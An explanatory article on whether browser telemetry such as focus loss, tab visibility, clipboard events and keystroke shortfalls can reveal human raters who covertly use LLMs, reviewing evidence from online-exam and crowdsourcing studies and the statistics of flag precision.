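# Browser telemetry for detecting human raters who secretly use LLMs

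## Human raters, covert LLM use and what a web page records

Companies that develop AI systems pay people to judge what those systems write. These raters may be crowdworkers on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or experts in a field like law or medicine. They compare two or more responses to the same prompt or score each one, and developers use these judgments to train and evaluate their models. The work can be tedious, and a large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, can produce a plausible judgment in seconds, so some raters may ask an LLM for the answer and submit it as their own.

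Online exams face a similar problem. Exam software often logs what the examinee does in the browser, especially whether the exam page stops being the active window and whether the examinee copies or pastes text. Researchers who run surveys and crowdsourced tasks keep similar logs. Such records of a person's interactions with a web page are called telemetry, or paradata in survey research. Whether telemetry can expose a rater who secretly uses an LLM is an open question. The published tests cover exams, surveys and writing tasks, but there appear to be none on preference labelling, the core of a rater's work.

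### What raters produce

A preference label is a rater's record of which of two or more AI responses is better. Many tasks also ask for ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 7 for helpfulness, and some add a rationale box, a free-text field where the rater explains the choice. Typing a rationale produces much more log data than the single click needed for a label or rating.

The best-known use of preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, raters rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several people judged the same output, the developer merges their rankings, for instance by majority vote. The developer then uses the merged rankings to train a reward model, which can score any output, including those no person has read. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts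 the LLM to produce higher-scoring outputs more often. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the LLM directly on the labels.

A common form of reward model gives each response a number, r, and predicts that a rater will prefer response A to response B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A two-point lead raises that chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The formula has no term for who made a label, so an LLM's verdict entered under a rater's name moves the scores as much as the same verdict from a human would.

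Human evaluation uses the same kind of judgment to measure systems. Raters compare the outputs of two systems, usually without knowing which system wrote which, and the developer reports how often each one won. Any label that a rater secretly got from an LLM counts directly toward that result. If the rater consulted one of the two systems being compared, that system helped grade its own output.

### Why a sensible label can still defeat the purpose

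If the LLM's answer is good, perhaps better than the rater's would have been, what the developer loses depends on why they wanted a person. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play.

Raters in the role Coyne calls extension apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. Covert LLM use does the least harm in this role. If the LLM applies the standards correctly, the developer's main loss is money, because it paid human wages for labels it could have bought from the LLM directly. It also no longer knows what its data contain, which it will want to know as soon as something goes wrong with them.

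The damage is greater where raters supply evidence. Coyne notes that majority voting on factual questions can rest on Condorcet-style reasoning, in which a majority of independent judges, each somewhat better than chance, is more reliable than any one of them. That argument depends on the judges being independent. If five raters put the same question to the same LLM, the developer gets one opinion five times and reads it as unanimous agreement. If the raters were meant to provide evidence of what a community thinks, much as in a poll, an LLM's answer is not a response from the population polled.

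The remaining role Coyne gives human raters is authority. A random or representative group of people can have some authority to decide how a system should behave because of who they are. An LLM consulted in secret doesn't have that authority, even if its verdicts are reasonable.

Behavioural scientists have found the same problem in their own data. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, argue that LLM-shaped answers mislead because researchers mistake them for human ones, and because these answers vary less than human answers and lean towards Western cultural norms. Mixed into a sample, they can exaggerate the typical response and hide real differences between people. The paper is about experiments and surveys, but the problem probably extends to preference data, because disagreement among raters is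 often the only sign that a question divides people.

The usual checks on label quality may not help much. Of the two that Coyne names, one compares a rater's answers with "gold" labels that the designers wrote, and the other measures how much raters agree. A capable LLM could do well on the gold labels, and widespread use of the same LLM could raise agreement. A developer who suspects covert use therefore has a reason to look at how raters arrived at their answers.

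### From a little help to none of one's own work

Rilla and colleagues distinguish two forms of LLM use. In partial LLM mediation, a person does the task but takes some of the answer from an LLM. In full LLM delegation, an AI agent completes the task with little or no human involvement. They place the two on a continuum with no clear cutoff.

Partial mediation by raters covers very different conduct. One rater pastes both responses into a chatbot, asks which is better and clicks accordingly. Another decides alone, then has the chatbot write the rationale. A third uses it only to translate a difficult prompt. Rilla and colleagues count translation as partial mediation, though they acknowledge that some people use LLMs for it innocently. Most developers would care a great deal about the first rater and less about the third, but all three may leave the page, copy something and come back.

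Full delegation relies on browser agents, AI systems that read a web page and click and type in it. Rilla and colleagues give OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and the open-source Browser-Use as examples, and note that such tools can briefly hand control back to the person when they reach a test meant to block bots. Because these agents work inside the page, they have less need to leave it.

### How a page notices that its user has left

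Raters normally work in a web page that runs a script in their browser. The browser notifies the script of events such as clicks and key presses. To keep a log, the script registers a "listener" for each type of event to be logged and records each event with its time.

Two different events can signal that a rater has gone elsewhere, and people often treat them as one. The first is a loss of focus, which means that the window no longer receives the user's typing. When the user clicks into another window or program, the browser fires a blur event in the page that lost focus, and it fires a focus event when the user returns. The blur event entry in the *Window* documentation on MDN, a widely used reference site for web developers, demonstrates this with a small page that turns grey and prints a warning when the reader clicks outside it. The event has worked across browsers since July 2015.

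A blur event contains very little information. It has a field for a second element involved in the change of focus, but browsers may leave that field empty for security reasons when the user moves out of the page. A text box also fires a blur event when the user clicks from it to a button on the same page. A tool that doesn't distinguish this from leaving the page will count a rater's ordinary movement around the form as departures. Below, "focus loss" means only that the whole window or tab has stopped being active.

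The other event, visibilitychange, fires when a page switches between "visible" and "hidden". *Page Visibility Level 2* (2022), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) specification that has since moved into the main HTML standard, defines a page as visible if at least part of it shows on at least one screen, and hidden if none of it shows on any. The specification was meant to save power and computing resources, for instance by letting a page pause a video that nobody can see, not to catch cheating. According to MDN's *Using the Page Visibility API*, a page becomes hidden when the user minimises the window, covers it completely with another program or switches to another tab, or when the screen locks.

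A page can lose focus while remaining visible. If a rater places the annotation page on the left half of the screen and a chatbot on the right, clicking into the chatbot to type a question takes focus away from the annotation page, and the browser fires a blur event. But the page is still in full view, so its state remains "visible" and no visibilitychange event occurs. A tool that listens only for visibility changes records an uninterrupted session. If the rater had instead opened the chatbot in another tab of the same window, the page would have both lost focus and become hidden, so a tool listening for either event would have detected the switch.

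Neither event records where the rater is looking. If the two windows are still side by side, the rater can click back into the annotation page and then read the chatbot's answer while the log shows a focused, visible page. The log can also show a hidden page when the rater hasn't visited another website, such as when the screen locks during a coffee break.

W3C's specification also has an accessibility exception, under which a page counts as visible whenever assistive technology, such as a screen reader, is attached to it. A rater who depends on such software could switch tabs repeatedly without the page ever becoming hidden. The number of "tab switches" a platform reports therefore depends on which event it counted. Figures from a tool that counts blur events are not comparable with figures from one that counts hidden pages, even for the same person doing the same thing.

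### Copying and pasting

W3C's *Clipboard API and events* (2026) defines the events for copying, cutting and pasting. When a user copies something from a page, the browser fires a copy event on that page. When a user pastes, it fires a paste event just before the text goes in, and a script that handles the event can read the text. The page can also cancel either action. Rilla and colleagues blocked copying and pasting in one of their own studies and still recorded who had tried.

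Each page receives only its own events. If a rater copies an answer inside a chatbot, the chatbot's page gets the copy event and the annotation page gets nothing until the rater pastes. A rater who reads the answer and retypes it never triggers a paste event.

A recent addition to W3C's draft has changed this slightly. The clipboardchange event fires when the contents of the computer's clipboard change, whichever program changed them. If the change happens while the page is out of focus, the browser holds the notification until the user returns. Chrome for Developers' *Test the clipboardchange event* explains that several changes during one absence produce a single event, with no history. The event gives an identifying number for the change and the type of data now on the clipboard, such as plain text or an image, but not the contents. Chromium's developers approved it for release in late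 2025, and Chromestatus's *Intent to Ship* (2025) gave version 143 as the target. MDN's *ClipboardChangeEvent* entry still labels it experimental and warns that some of the most widely used browsers don't support it.

An annotation page could use this event to detect that a rater left and came back with new text on the clipboard, which is more than a blur event shows. But the event is the same whether that text is a chatbot's verdict or a friend's address.

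### A real log: Crowd_Frame

Crowd_Frame is an open tool for building crowdsourced tasks, and it logs nearly everything described so far. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a doctoral thesis at the University of Udine on using crowds to check facts, documents the tool in detail. The workers in the thesis mostly judged whether public statements were true. A Crowd_Frame task can ask for a rating, a web address as evidence or a written justification, so it closely resembles a preference-labelling task with a rationale box.

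Crowd_Frame lets the requester, who sets up the task, switch each type of event on or off. For window focus and blur, it stores only the time. For a copy or cut, it stores the time and the page element involved, and for a paste it keeps the pasted text. It records each key press with its time, groups the presses until the worker pauses for a second, and reconstructs the typed text. It samples the mouse position every 100 milliseconds. It also logs clicks, scrolling, selected text, keyboard shortcuts and the worker's IP address. Its list of events does not include visibility changes, so it would detect a rater clicking into a chatbot in a neighbouring window but could not distinguish that from a switch to another tab.

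Two of the less obvious entries could matter for raters. A resize event records the new dimensions whenever a worker resizes the window, as a rater might do to make room for a chatbot beside it. The tool also logs the new value and the time whenever a worker picks a new option in a set of radio buttons, the usual form of a preference question. A developer could therefore check whether a rater left the page, came back and then changed an answer.

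Every entry has two timestamps, one from the worker's computer and one that the server adds on receipt. The server polls for new messages every 20 seconds by default and collects them in batches. Messages can arrive out of order, so each also has a sequence number. The timestamps from the worker's computer are better for measuring how long the worker was away.

Soprano piloted the logger on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with every event type switched on, to estimate running costs. The 46 workers generated 12,051 log requests, a mean of 262 each and a median of 155, with individual totals ranging from 11 to 1,192. Mouse movements were the most common entry, followed by scrolls and clicks. Logging cost a little over four dollars per million requests, or about five cents for the whole pilot. The pilot did not test whether the logs can reveal AI use. It shows that a developer can collect this data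 for almost nothing, but interpreting it is harder.

### From events to features

A raw log of several hundred entries per person is of little use until analysts reduce it to a few numbers, called features. Suppose a rater has to compare two responses and write a short rationale. In the log, the page loads at 0 seconds and the rater copies text at 20 seconds. The window loses focus at 21 seconds and regains it at 66 seconds. At 68 seconds the rater pastes 48 words (290 characters) into the rationale box, then types ten more characters. The rater selects "Response B" at 78 seconds and submits at 80 seconds.

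The number of focus losses is one. Time away is the total time between each blur event and the next focus event, which here is 45 seconds, more than half of the task time. The number of words pasted is 48. Keystrokes per character is the number of key presses that produced text divided by the number of characters submitted, here 10 divided by 300, or about 0.03. Someone who typed the whole rationale would score at least 1, and usually more because of corrections. A score far below 1 indicates a keystroke shortfall, meaning that the log has far fewer key presses than typing the text would need.

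An analyst can then set a rule by hand, such as flagging anyone who was away from the page for more than 30 seconds and pasted more than 20 words, or derive one by fitting a statistical model to all the features. Either way, somebody has to choose the cutoff that determines who gets accused.

Even a log as suspicious as this hypothetical one could come from a rater who keeps notes in a word processor. The rater might copy a passage to quote it, switch to the notes, draft two sentences there and paste them back.

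### What lies outside the page

No feature can show which of these happened, because browsers deliberately keep pages apart. A script on the annotation page can detect from the blur event that the rater left, but it cannot find out which website or program they opened or what they did there.

Browser telemetry cannot record what a rater does on another device, such as a phone or second computer. A rater can photograph the screen with a phone, ask a chatbot which response is better and click the answer. The browser will record that the page stayed open and the rater then made a choice. Rilla and colleagues also mention assistants such as Gemini Live that can view a user's screen and give guidance. These don't require copying and pasting either.

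Collecting more information than this requires tools with wider access than a web page has, such as a browser extension, a screen recorder or a webcam. An ordinary page can record only indirect signs of LLM use, so it is important to know how often those signs are misleading.

### Measuring how well a flag works

Four numbers describe how well a flag performs. The base rate is the share of all raters in the pool who use AI covertly. Recall, which some researchers call sensitivity, is the share of those users whom the flag catches. The false-positive rate is the share of people who did not use AI but whom the system flags anyway. Precision is the share of flagged people who did use AI. Take an invented pool of 1,000 raters:

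| | Used AI covertly | Did not use AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is 70 out of 100, or 70%, and the false-positive rate is 90 out of 900, or 10%. Precision is only 70 out of 160, about 44%, so most of the people the system flags did nothing wrong, even though the recall and false-positive rate seem respectable for a simple automatic check.

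It is easy to confuse precision with the false-positive rate, and the confusion is costly. A false-positive rate of 10% does not mean that 10% of accusations are false. In the table, 56% of them are. The formula that connects the four numbers shows why:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

The same flag, with the same recall and false-positive rate, has a precision of 12.5% if 2% of raters use AI covertly and 82% if 40% do. A developer therefore needs some idea of the base rate to know how far to trust a flag, but estimates of it are unreliable. Rilla and colleagues note that text classifiers, behavioural signs and workers' own reports all gave different figures for one crowdsourcing task.

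If the developer flags every rater whose page loses focus even once, recall and the false-positive rate both rise. Requiring a long absence and a large paste lowers both. Whether missed LLM use or a false positive is worse depends on what happens to flagged raters, since a false positive does more harm if the developer withholds pay than if it only rechecks their labels.

Filling in the table requires knowing which people used AI. Researchers can run a study in which, for example, they tell some participants to use a chatbot and others not to, or they can ask people afterwards, though the answers may not be honest. A company monitoring its own raters usually has only the last column, which shows that 160 were flagged and 840 were not.

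## The case from online exams for focus loss and copying

The best evidence that leaving a page reveals outside help comes from an experiment in which researchers invited half of the participants to look up answers. *PageFocus*, by Diedenhofen and Musch, presents a short script that records whether and how often a person leaves a web page for another window or tab. They tried it on a knowledge test that 115 people took in a laboratory and 186 took online, with questions that were hard to answer from memory but easy to look up. The invited half scored significantly higher, so at least some of them had looked up answers.

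The script had very high sensitivity (recall) and specificity in detecting people who left the test page. Specificity here is the share of people who stayed on the page whom the script recorded as staying.

Few studies of cheating have this kind of ground truth. Diedenhofen and Musch decided which participants would be invited to look up answers, so they could check the log against those assignments without relying on confessions or suspicious behavior. The assignments didn't perfectly identify who cheated, since an invited participant could decline to look anything up and an uninvited one could cheat anyway.

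Two features of the experiment probably make the method look better than it is. The sensitivity and specificity measure how well the script detects leaving the page, not cheating. The invited participants also had permission, so unlike raters who are breaking the rules, they had no reason to hide what they were doing by using a phone.

The help also came from a web search, not an LLM. This should make little difference for a chatbot in another tab, because the page loses focus whichever site the person opens. The experiment provides no evidence about an assistant that works inside the page.

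### Incentives, warnings and a second way to check

In a second study, 510 people online took a knowledge test with answers that were easy to look up, and a reasoning task using visual patterns (matrices) with answers they could not look up. One group could win a cash reward for top scores, a second entered a lottery that did not depend on performance, and a third got no incentive. PageFocus showed more cheating in the group rewarded for performance, but only on the knowledge test.

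The restriction to those questions is the most persuasive part of the result. Boredom or an incoming email should draw people away from both tasks, whereas a reward for top scorers gives them a reason to leave only where leaving could improve their score. The matrices would be a weaker control today, because LLMs that accept images can attempt such puzzles from a screenshot. Raters may behave similarly, since a bonus for matching gold labels gives them more reason to get outside help on the items that determine the bonus.

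The script could also show a popup asking participants not to cheat, which reduced cheating. Diedenhofen and Musch recommend routine use of PageFocus on online achievement tests to detect and prevent cheating. But if a developer showed raters a similar popup and focus losses fell, the developer could not tell from the browser log which raters had stopped using an LLM and which had moved it to a phone.

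In *Caught in the Act*, Steger, Schroeders and Wilhelm (2020) gave 315 people a knowledge test online without supervision and then in a supervised laboratory, and used the change in each person's performance to study cheating. The best predictors were telemetry (reaction times and switching between browser tabs) and performance on extremely difficult questions. Questionnaires about honesty and the tendency to claim knowledge one lacks did not predict cheating. Cheating is again inferred, since people can do worse in a laboratory for other reasons, but the inference does not depend on the tab switches being tested. That makes the test fairer than one that uses the same events both to define cheating and to detect it.

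### Copying a question and then leaving

Focus loss has many innocent causes, so some researchers look for it in combination with copying. *A Visual Analytics Approach to Facilitate the Proctoring of Online Exams* (2021) describes a system for reviewing exam recordings, which its developers tried on a mock exam. The developers assume that a student who copies and pastes without leaving the page is moving text around within it. If blur and focus events surround the copying and pasting, the student may have taken a question elsewhere and brought back an answer. The developers needed video to catch students who cheated with mobile phones while the exam page stayed open.

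Wilcox and Pollock (2019), in *Investigating students' behavior and performance in online conceptual assessment*, counted how often students copied from four physics tests and then left the test's tab, three years before ChatGPT. Their data covered 1,287 students in introductory courses and 308 in upper-division courses, which students take later in a degree. Students were told to finish in one sitting without notes, textbooks or Google. A script logged copying and checked whether the test's tab was still visible four seconds after each change of focus.

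About half of the students left the tab for more than four seconds at least once. Only 147 of the introductory students (11%) and 22 of the upper-division students (7%) copied any text. Copying was usually followed by a sustained absence, which began within five seconds after 654 of the 861 copy events in the introductory courses and 56 of the 67 in the upper-division courses. Wilcox and Pollock could not see where the students went, but point out that searching the web for a question would produce this pattern.

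Requiring a copy event therefore reduces the share of students flagged from about half to about a tenth. It also misses students who retype the question or take a screenshot, because the script could not detect either.

### The programming exam that Akçapınar studied

These studies concern web searches or outside help in general. Akçapınar (2025), in *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams Through Behavior Analytics*, looked specifically for LLM use. He analysed the final exam of an introductory programming course at Hacettepe University in Turkey, which 52 first-year students took in a computer laboratory with the instructor present. Some used the laboratory's computers and others used their own. The exam had 25 multiple-choice questions, shown one at a time, and the order of the questions and their options varied between students. Students had 90 seconds for each question and could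 not go back. They were told not to open any other page or program.

Akçapınar used three of the many kinds of interaction that the exam software logged: how often each student selected text, how often they right-clicked, and how often the exam page lost focus. He chose them by examining browser extensions that students use to cheat, such as AnswerAI. With such an extension, a student highlights the question, which the log records as a text selection, then right-clicks and picks the extension from the menu. A window with an answer and an explanation appears at the right of the page, and the exam page loses focus. Copying the question into ChatGPT in another tab would instead produce a copy event and a focus loss, but not necessarily a right-click.

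Akçapınar totaled the three counts over the whole exam and grouped the students with k-means clustering, which divides them into a chosen number of groups, k, so that each student's counts are as close as possible to their group's average. He had the software try every k from two to eight, and six separated the groups best. The method uses no information about who cheated, so the researcher has to decide what the groups mean.

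| Cluster | Students | Pattern in the log | Mean score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 3 | Frequent text selection, right-clicks and focus loss | 82.67 |
| C2 | 34 | No suspicious behaviour, according to Akçapınar | 40.94 |
| C3 | 6 | Frequent focus loss, little text selection, no right-clicks | 72.00 |
| C4 | 4 | Frequent text selection, right-clicks and focus loss | 77.27 |
| C5 | 1 | Frequent text selection only | 32.00 |
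| C6 | 4 | Frequent text selection, right-clicks and focus loss | 57.00 |

Akçapınar concludes that the 11 students in C1, C4 and C6 very likely used AI extensions, because ordinary exam-taking never requires repeating all three actions together. He suspects that the six in C3 used something like ChatGPT in another tab or window. These 17 students are 33% of the class. Akçapınar had noticed during the exam that some students select text just to keep their place while reading, so he does not count the student in C5.

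The 17 students averaged about 72 points, 31 more than the students in C2. The advantage over C2 was about 42 points for students in C1 but only 16 for those in C6, whose logs showed the same three behaviours. Each of these clusters had three or four students, so one or two people could change the averages considerably.

### The same exam under a second rule

A whole-exam total of 20 focus losses could mean one on each of 20 questions or 20 within a single minute. Akçapınar (2026), in *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics*, therefore reanalyzed the same students' logs question by question. He flagged a response if the student copied text, lost focus or right-clicked at least once while that question was on the screen. He dropped text selection because students may select text simply to help them read.

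Twenty-five students had no flagged questions, four had one or two, and nobody had three or four. The other 23 had at least five, and most of them had flags on more than half of the exam. Akçapınar put his cutoff in the gap and labelled those 23 students (44%) high-risk and the other 29 low-risk. Any cutoff between 9% and 20% of the questions would have produced the same two groups. A cutoff in such a gap is much easier to defend than one that separates similar people, but a developer looking at rater logs would be lucky to find a gap like this.

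The two groups' scores also differed. Thirteen of the 23 high-risk students scored 80 or more, while the highest score among the 29 low-risk students was 76. If the labels were unrelated to the scores, the chance that all 13 top scorers would fall in the high-risk group would be about two in a million. Among the 12 students with flags on at least 20 of the 25 questions, 11 scored 80 or more. Akçapınar did not use the scores to assign the labels, so the labeling method did not guarantee this agreement, but he says that the agreement does not independently validate the labels.

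The first analysis classed 33% of the students as suspicious and the second classed 44%, although both used data from the same exam. Since only 18 students were outside C2 in the first analysis, at least five of the 23 high-risk students must have been in C2, the cluster Akçapınar had described as free of suspicious behaviour. Some may have copied text, which the first analysis did not count, and others may have had modest totals spread over many questions. A student could therefore have been considered unsuspicious in 2025 and high-risk in 2026 because the analyst summarised the log differently.

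The scores in the two papers are also inconsistent. The averages and spreads published in 2025 allow at most six students outside C2 to have scored 80 or more. At least seven of the 13 top scorers would then have to be in C2, but its scores are too low and too tightly grouped to include that many. Akçapınar may have marked the exam differently the second time, which anyone relying on the score comparison would need to check.

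Neither study verified AI use. Nobody inspected the students' computers for extensions, and neither paper reports interviews or confessions. The 2026 paper calls the labels "a behavioral proxy for risk" and recommends against using its predictions for discipline.

The same caution applies to the 73.7% precision reported in the 2026 paper, which a reader could easily misuse. Akçapınar trained models to predict the high-risk label from students' activity on the course website in the first eight weeks of the semester. Of the 19 students whom the best model predicted to be high-risk, 14 had the label. The figure measures agreement with the label, and the precision in detecting AI use is unknown for this exam.

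### From higher scores to AI use

The scores might make up for the missing verification. The argument is that students who repeatedly broke the rules did far better than their classmates, so breaking the rules must have helped them, and an LLM is the most likely source of that help. The course records give some support to the claim that breaking the rules helped. On average, the high-risk students had submitted 4.0 assignments, against 8.8 for the low-risk students, and had watched course videos on fewer than half as many days. One would not expect the group that had done less of the work to get all the best scores. Some of these students may have already known how to program, which would explain why they scored well and studied little, but not why they kept leaving an exam page they had been told to stay on.

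The inference that this help came from AI is weaker. Akçapınar argues that other kinds of cheating were unlikely because the questions came in random order with a tight time limit, and students could not return to earlier ones. These measures make it hard to copy from a neighbour, but they do much less to stop a student from searching the web, opening saved notes or messaging a friend, all of which are possible within 90 seconds. If a question contained code, a student could also paste it into an editor and run it. Each of these would break the rules, raise the score and take focus away from the page without involving an LLM.

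Wilcox and Pollock found that introductory physics students who copied text from a test question answered it correctly 77% of the time, compared with 58% for students who had not copied from it. The same students also did better on the questions they copied than on the ones they did not, so stronger students copying more does not fully explain the gap. Copying, leaving the page and higher scores went together in 2019, when the likely source of help was a search engine.

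Among upper-division students the relation reversed, and those who copied text scored about half a standard deviation lower than those who did not. Wilcox and Pollock plausibly suggest that weaker students may have searched for solutions to both kinds of test but found useful material only for the introductory ones. Solutions to those tests were available on paid websites such as Chegg and Course Hero, but Wilcox and Pollock found none for the upper-division tests. An LLM can attempt questions with no posted solutions, so the upper-division pattern might well look different now.

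Leaving the page, without evidence of copying, predicts scores even less well. In *Student behavior and test security in online conceptual assessment* (2019), 124 of 207 physics students had at least one focus loss of more than four seconds. They scored about 3% lower than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Cheating on Unproctored Online Exams*, 70% of students in an online biology course left the test page to view other material on their computers. The share fell to 15% after a warning that the software could detect cheating and that penalties would be harsh, but the researchers found no evidence that exam performance changed.

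A higher score is therefore decent evidence that a student got useful help, but it shows little about the source of that help. An unchanged score does not rule out cheating, since cheating does not always improve scores. Even this indirect check is usually unavailable for raters, because most preference labels have no answer key.

### Response times in ALEKS

A much larger study offers evidence more specific to AI use, but it does not identify individuals. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12.2 million response times from the placement test of ALEKS, McGraw Hill's online mathematics platform. More than 400 American colleges use the test to decide which mathematics course a new student may enter. About 4.5 million of the response times came from sessions supervised by a person at campus testing centres, and 7.7 million came from unsupervised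 sessions elsewhere.

The researchers compared two types of question. Word problems, which they call AI-susceptible, consist entirely of text, so a student can paste one into a chatbot and copy back the answer. Graph problems, which they call AI-resistant, require the student to read and manipulate a plot on the screen, which makes them much harder to hand to a chatbot. If students were using chatbots, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems, starting when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and only where nobody was watching.

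The model for this comparison is fairly simple. For each question and each quarter of the year,

average log response time = question effect + quarter effect + β × S × T,

where S is 1 for a word problem and 0 for a graph problem, and T is the number of quarters since ChatGPT's release, or 0 before it. The question effect absorbs the fact that some questions always take longer. The quarter effect absorbs anything that speeds up or slows down every question at once, such as a change to the platform. What remains, β, is the rate at which word problems pulled away from graph problems after ChatGPT.

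In unsupervised sessions β was −0.0112, a relative decline of 1.1% per quarter. Over eleven quarters this compounds to a decline of 11.6% (1 − e^(−0.0112 × 11); 95% confidence interval 6.5% to 16.3%). In supervised sessions the change was practically zero. Before ChatGPT, the two question types had followed parallel trends in both settings.

Students working unsupervised became faster and more accurate on word problems, which they could paste into a chatbot. If better teaching or easier questions had caused the faster times, times should have fallen in the supervised testing centres as well. On a separate, randomly assigned set of questions, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to a graph problem, fell by 25% in supervised sessions and rose by 85% in unsupervised ones.

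Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe AI use directly, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule out every other explanation. Students were not randomly assigned to supervision, and four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill. Still, it is hard to think of another cause that would begin with ChatGPT, affect mainly text problems and disappear under supervision. The study gives stronger evidence than either of Akçapınar's that LLMs in particular changed students' logged behaviour.

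The flat result under supervision also contrasts with Akçapınar's exam, where a third or more of the students behaved suspiciously with an instructor in the room. The settings differ, and staff at a testing centre may watch more closely than a lecturer whose students bring their own laptops. But the contrast is a reason not to treat his 33% or 44% as a typical rate of AI use in supervised exams.

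We also can't tell from the 11.6% how many students used AI. If a chatbot halves the time a question takes, and nothing else changed, AI use on about 18% of the unsupervised word problems would produce the observed decline. If it cuts the time to a fifth, about 8% would be enough. A developer with years of timing data could look for a similar shift among raters by comparing tasks that are easy to paste into a chatbot with tasks that are not. Such a shift would suggest that some raters had started using LLMs, but any one rater could still be answering quickly because they are good at the job.

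## The case from crowd work for pasted text and missing keystrokes

Much paid online work requires workers to enter text in a box. If the page records too few keystrokes to account for the text, the worker did not type it there. Checking this requires neither an answer key nor a judgment about writing style, so pasted text and keystroke shortfalls are the most promising telemetry for raters who write rationales.

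Researchers who hire crowdworkers mostly rely on weaker signs. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in natural language processing. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 58 had collected it to evaluate model outputs, which is what raters do. Forty-four had noticed LLM-written responses. Of those 44, 28 cited an AI-like writing style as a sign, and 28 cited unusually fast completion. Judgments of style are subjective, and completion speed is an unreliable sign.

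### Pasted summaries in 2023

The first well-known estimate of LLM use among crowdworkers came about six months after ChatGPT's release. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 per summary to condense abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words. They chose the task because it is laborious for people and easy for an LLM. A script logged every key press, copy and paste.

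They also trained a text classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from summaries that workers had written for an earlier study, before such tools existed. It correctly classified about 99% of the summaries held back from training. The estimate of 33–46% comes from applying the classifier to the 46 new summaries. It classed 21 (46%) as synthetic at a probability cutoff of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a cutoff of 98%.

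The log served as a check on the classifier. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, including all 15 that the classifier labeled synthetic at the stricter cutoff. It labeled the five summaries typed without any pasting as human. It also labeled 26 of the pasted summaries as human, many of which can be explained by how workers used the abstract. They often pasted difficult phrases from it, or the whole abstract, as a starting point.

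The researchers therefore measured how much of each pasted summary came from the abstract, using the longest unbroken run of text that the two shared. In 13 pasted summaries, this run was less than a tenth of the abstract's length, and the classifier labeled ten of them synthetic.

A month later the group ran the task with 161 workers on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025) estimates LLM use at 33% to 35%, depending on which of three methods is used to count the classifier's results. This time 53% of the workers had copied and pasted. The classifier labeled 55% of their summaries synthetic, compared with 9% of the other workers' summaries.

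Both studies used the log to test the classifier, but the same numbers can also be read the other way round. Treating the classifier's verdict as the truth, which it only approximates, gives these results for pasting as a flag:

| Platform and flag | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, any pasting | 37% | 100% | 84% |
| Mechanical Turk, pasting with under 10% overlap | 77% | 67% | 10% |
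| Prolific, any copying and pasting | 55% | 87% | 36% |

Checking where pasted text came from improved precision far more than checking only whether text was pasted, but it lowered recall by a third. The Mechanical Turk figures are all imprecise because they come from only 46 summaries. On Prolific, overlap with the abstract was less effective at separating synthetic summaries from human ones. In the preprint of the later paper, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) report that among summaries involving copied text, 91% of the synthetic ones shared less than a fifth of their text with the abstract, but so did 71% of the human ones. The preprint also describes the 55% as summaries where workers "copied" text, while the published version says they "copy-pasted" it, so it is unclear which events the flag counted.

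Asking the workers would not have reliably shown who used an LLM. In a follow-up experiment with 720 people, Veselovsky and colleagues looked for two signs that should produce few false positives. One was a set of four blank lines that ChatGPT's page added to copied text when the user dragged the selection too far. The other was finishing faster than someone who reads 400 words a minute and types 80, which means under two and a quarter minutes for a 400-word abstract and a 100-word summary. Thirty-one workers showed at least one sign, but only 11 of them admitted using AI, although the survey promised no penalty. Another 31 workers admitted it but showed neither sign.

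### Why a single paste gives only an upper bound

A pilot study at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development shows how easily a paste rate can be treated as an estimate of AI use. Rilla and colleagues tracked copying and pasting on one page of a Prolific survey, where participants answered an open-ended question. Forty-five per cent of participants copied, pasted or did both.

Some of those answers were plainly an LLM's work, such as abstract summaries of all the instructions so far. But the log showed only that 45% had copied or pasted, which the researchers say suggests "potential cases" of LLM use. Elsewhere in the paper they make a much stronger claim, that there were "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions". The 45% includes anyone who copied a word to look it up or moved a sentence from the end of an answer to the beginning.

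The 45% is best read as an upper bound on LLM use through the clipboard on that page, not on all LLM use, because it leaves out anyone who read an answer off a phone and typed it in. In the main study, the researchers blocked pasting and added several bot checks, and only 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste. This drop doesn't show that LLM use fell, since some participants may have found another way to use one.

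### Comparing key presses with the finished answer

A better method is to check whether the recorded key presses could have produced the text. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) applies it to 928 participants in three studies on Prolific between May and July 2025. A script flagged participants who pasted text or had far too few keystrokes for the length of their answer. The researchers then compared each flagged participant's detected keystrokes with the final answer by hand.

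Comparing the logged typing with the answer by hand clears many of the innocent pastes. If a participant typed some sentences and then rearranged them by pasting, the log still contains enough typing to account for the answer. About 9% of participants remained under suspicion after this step, even though the studies had used measures to deter cheating.

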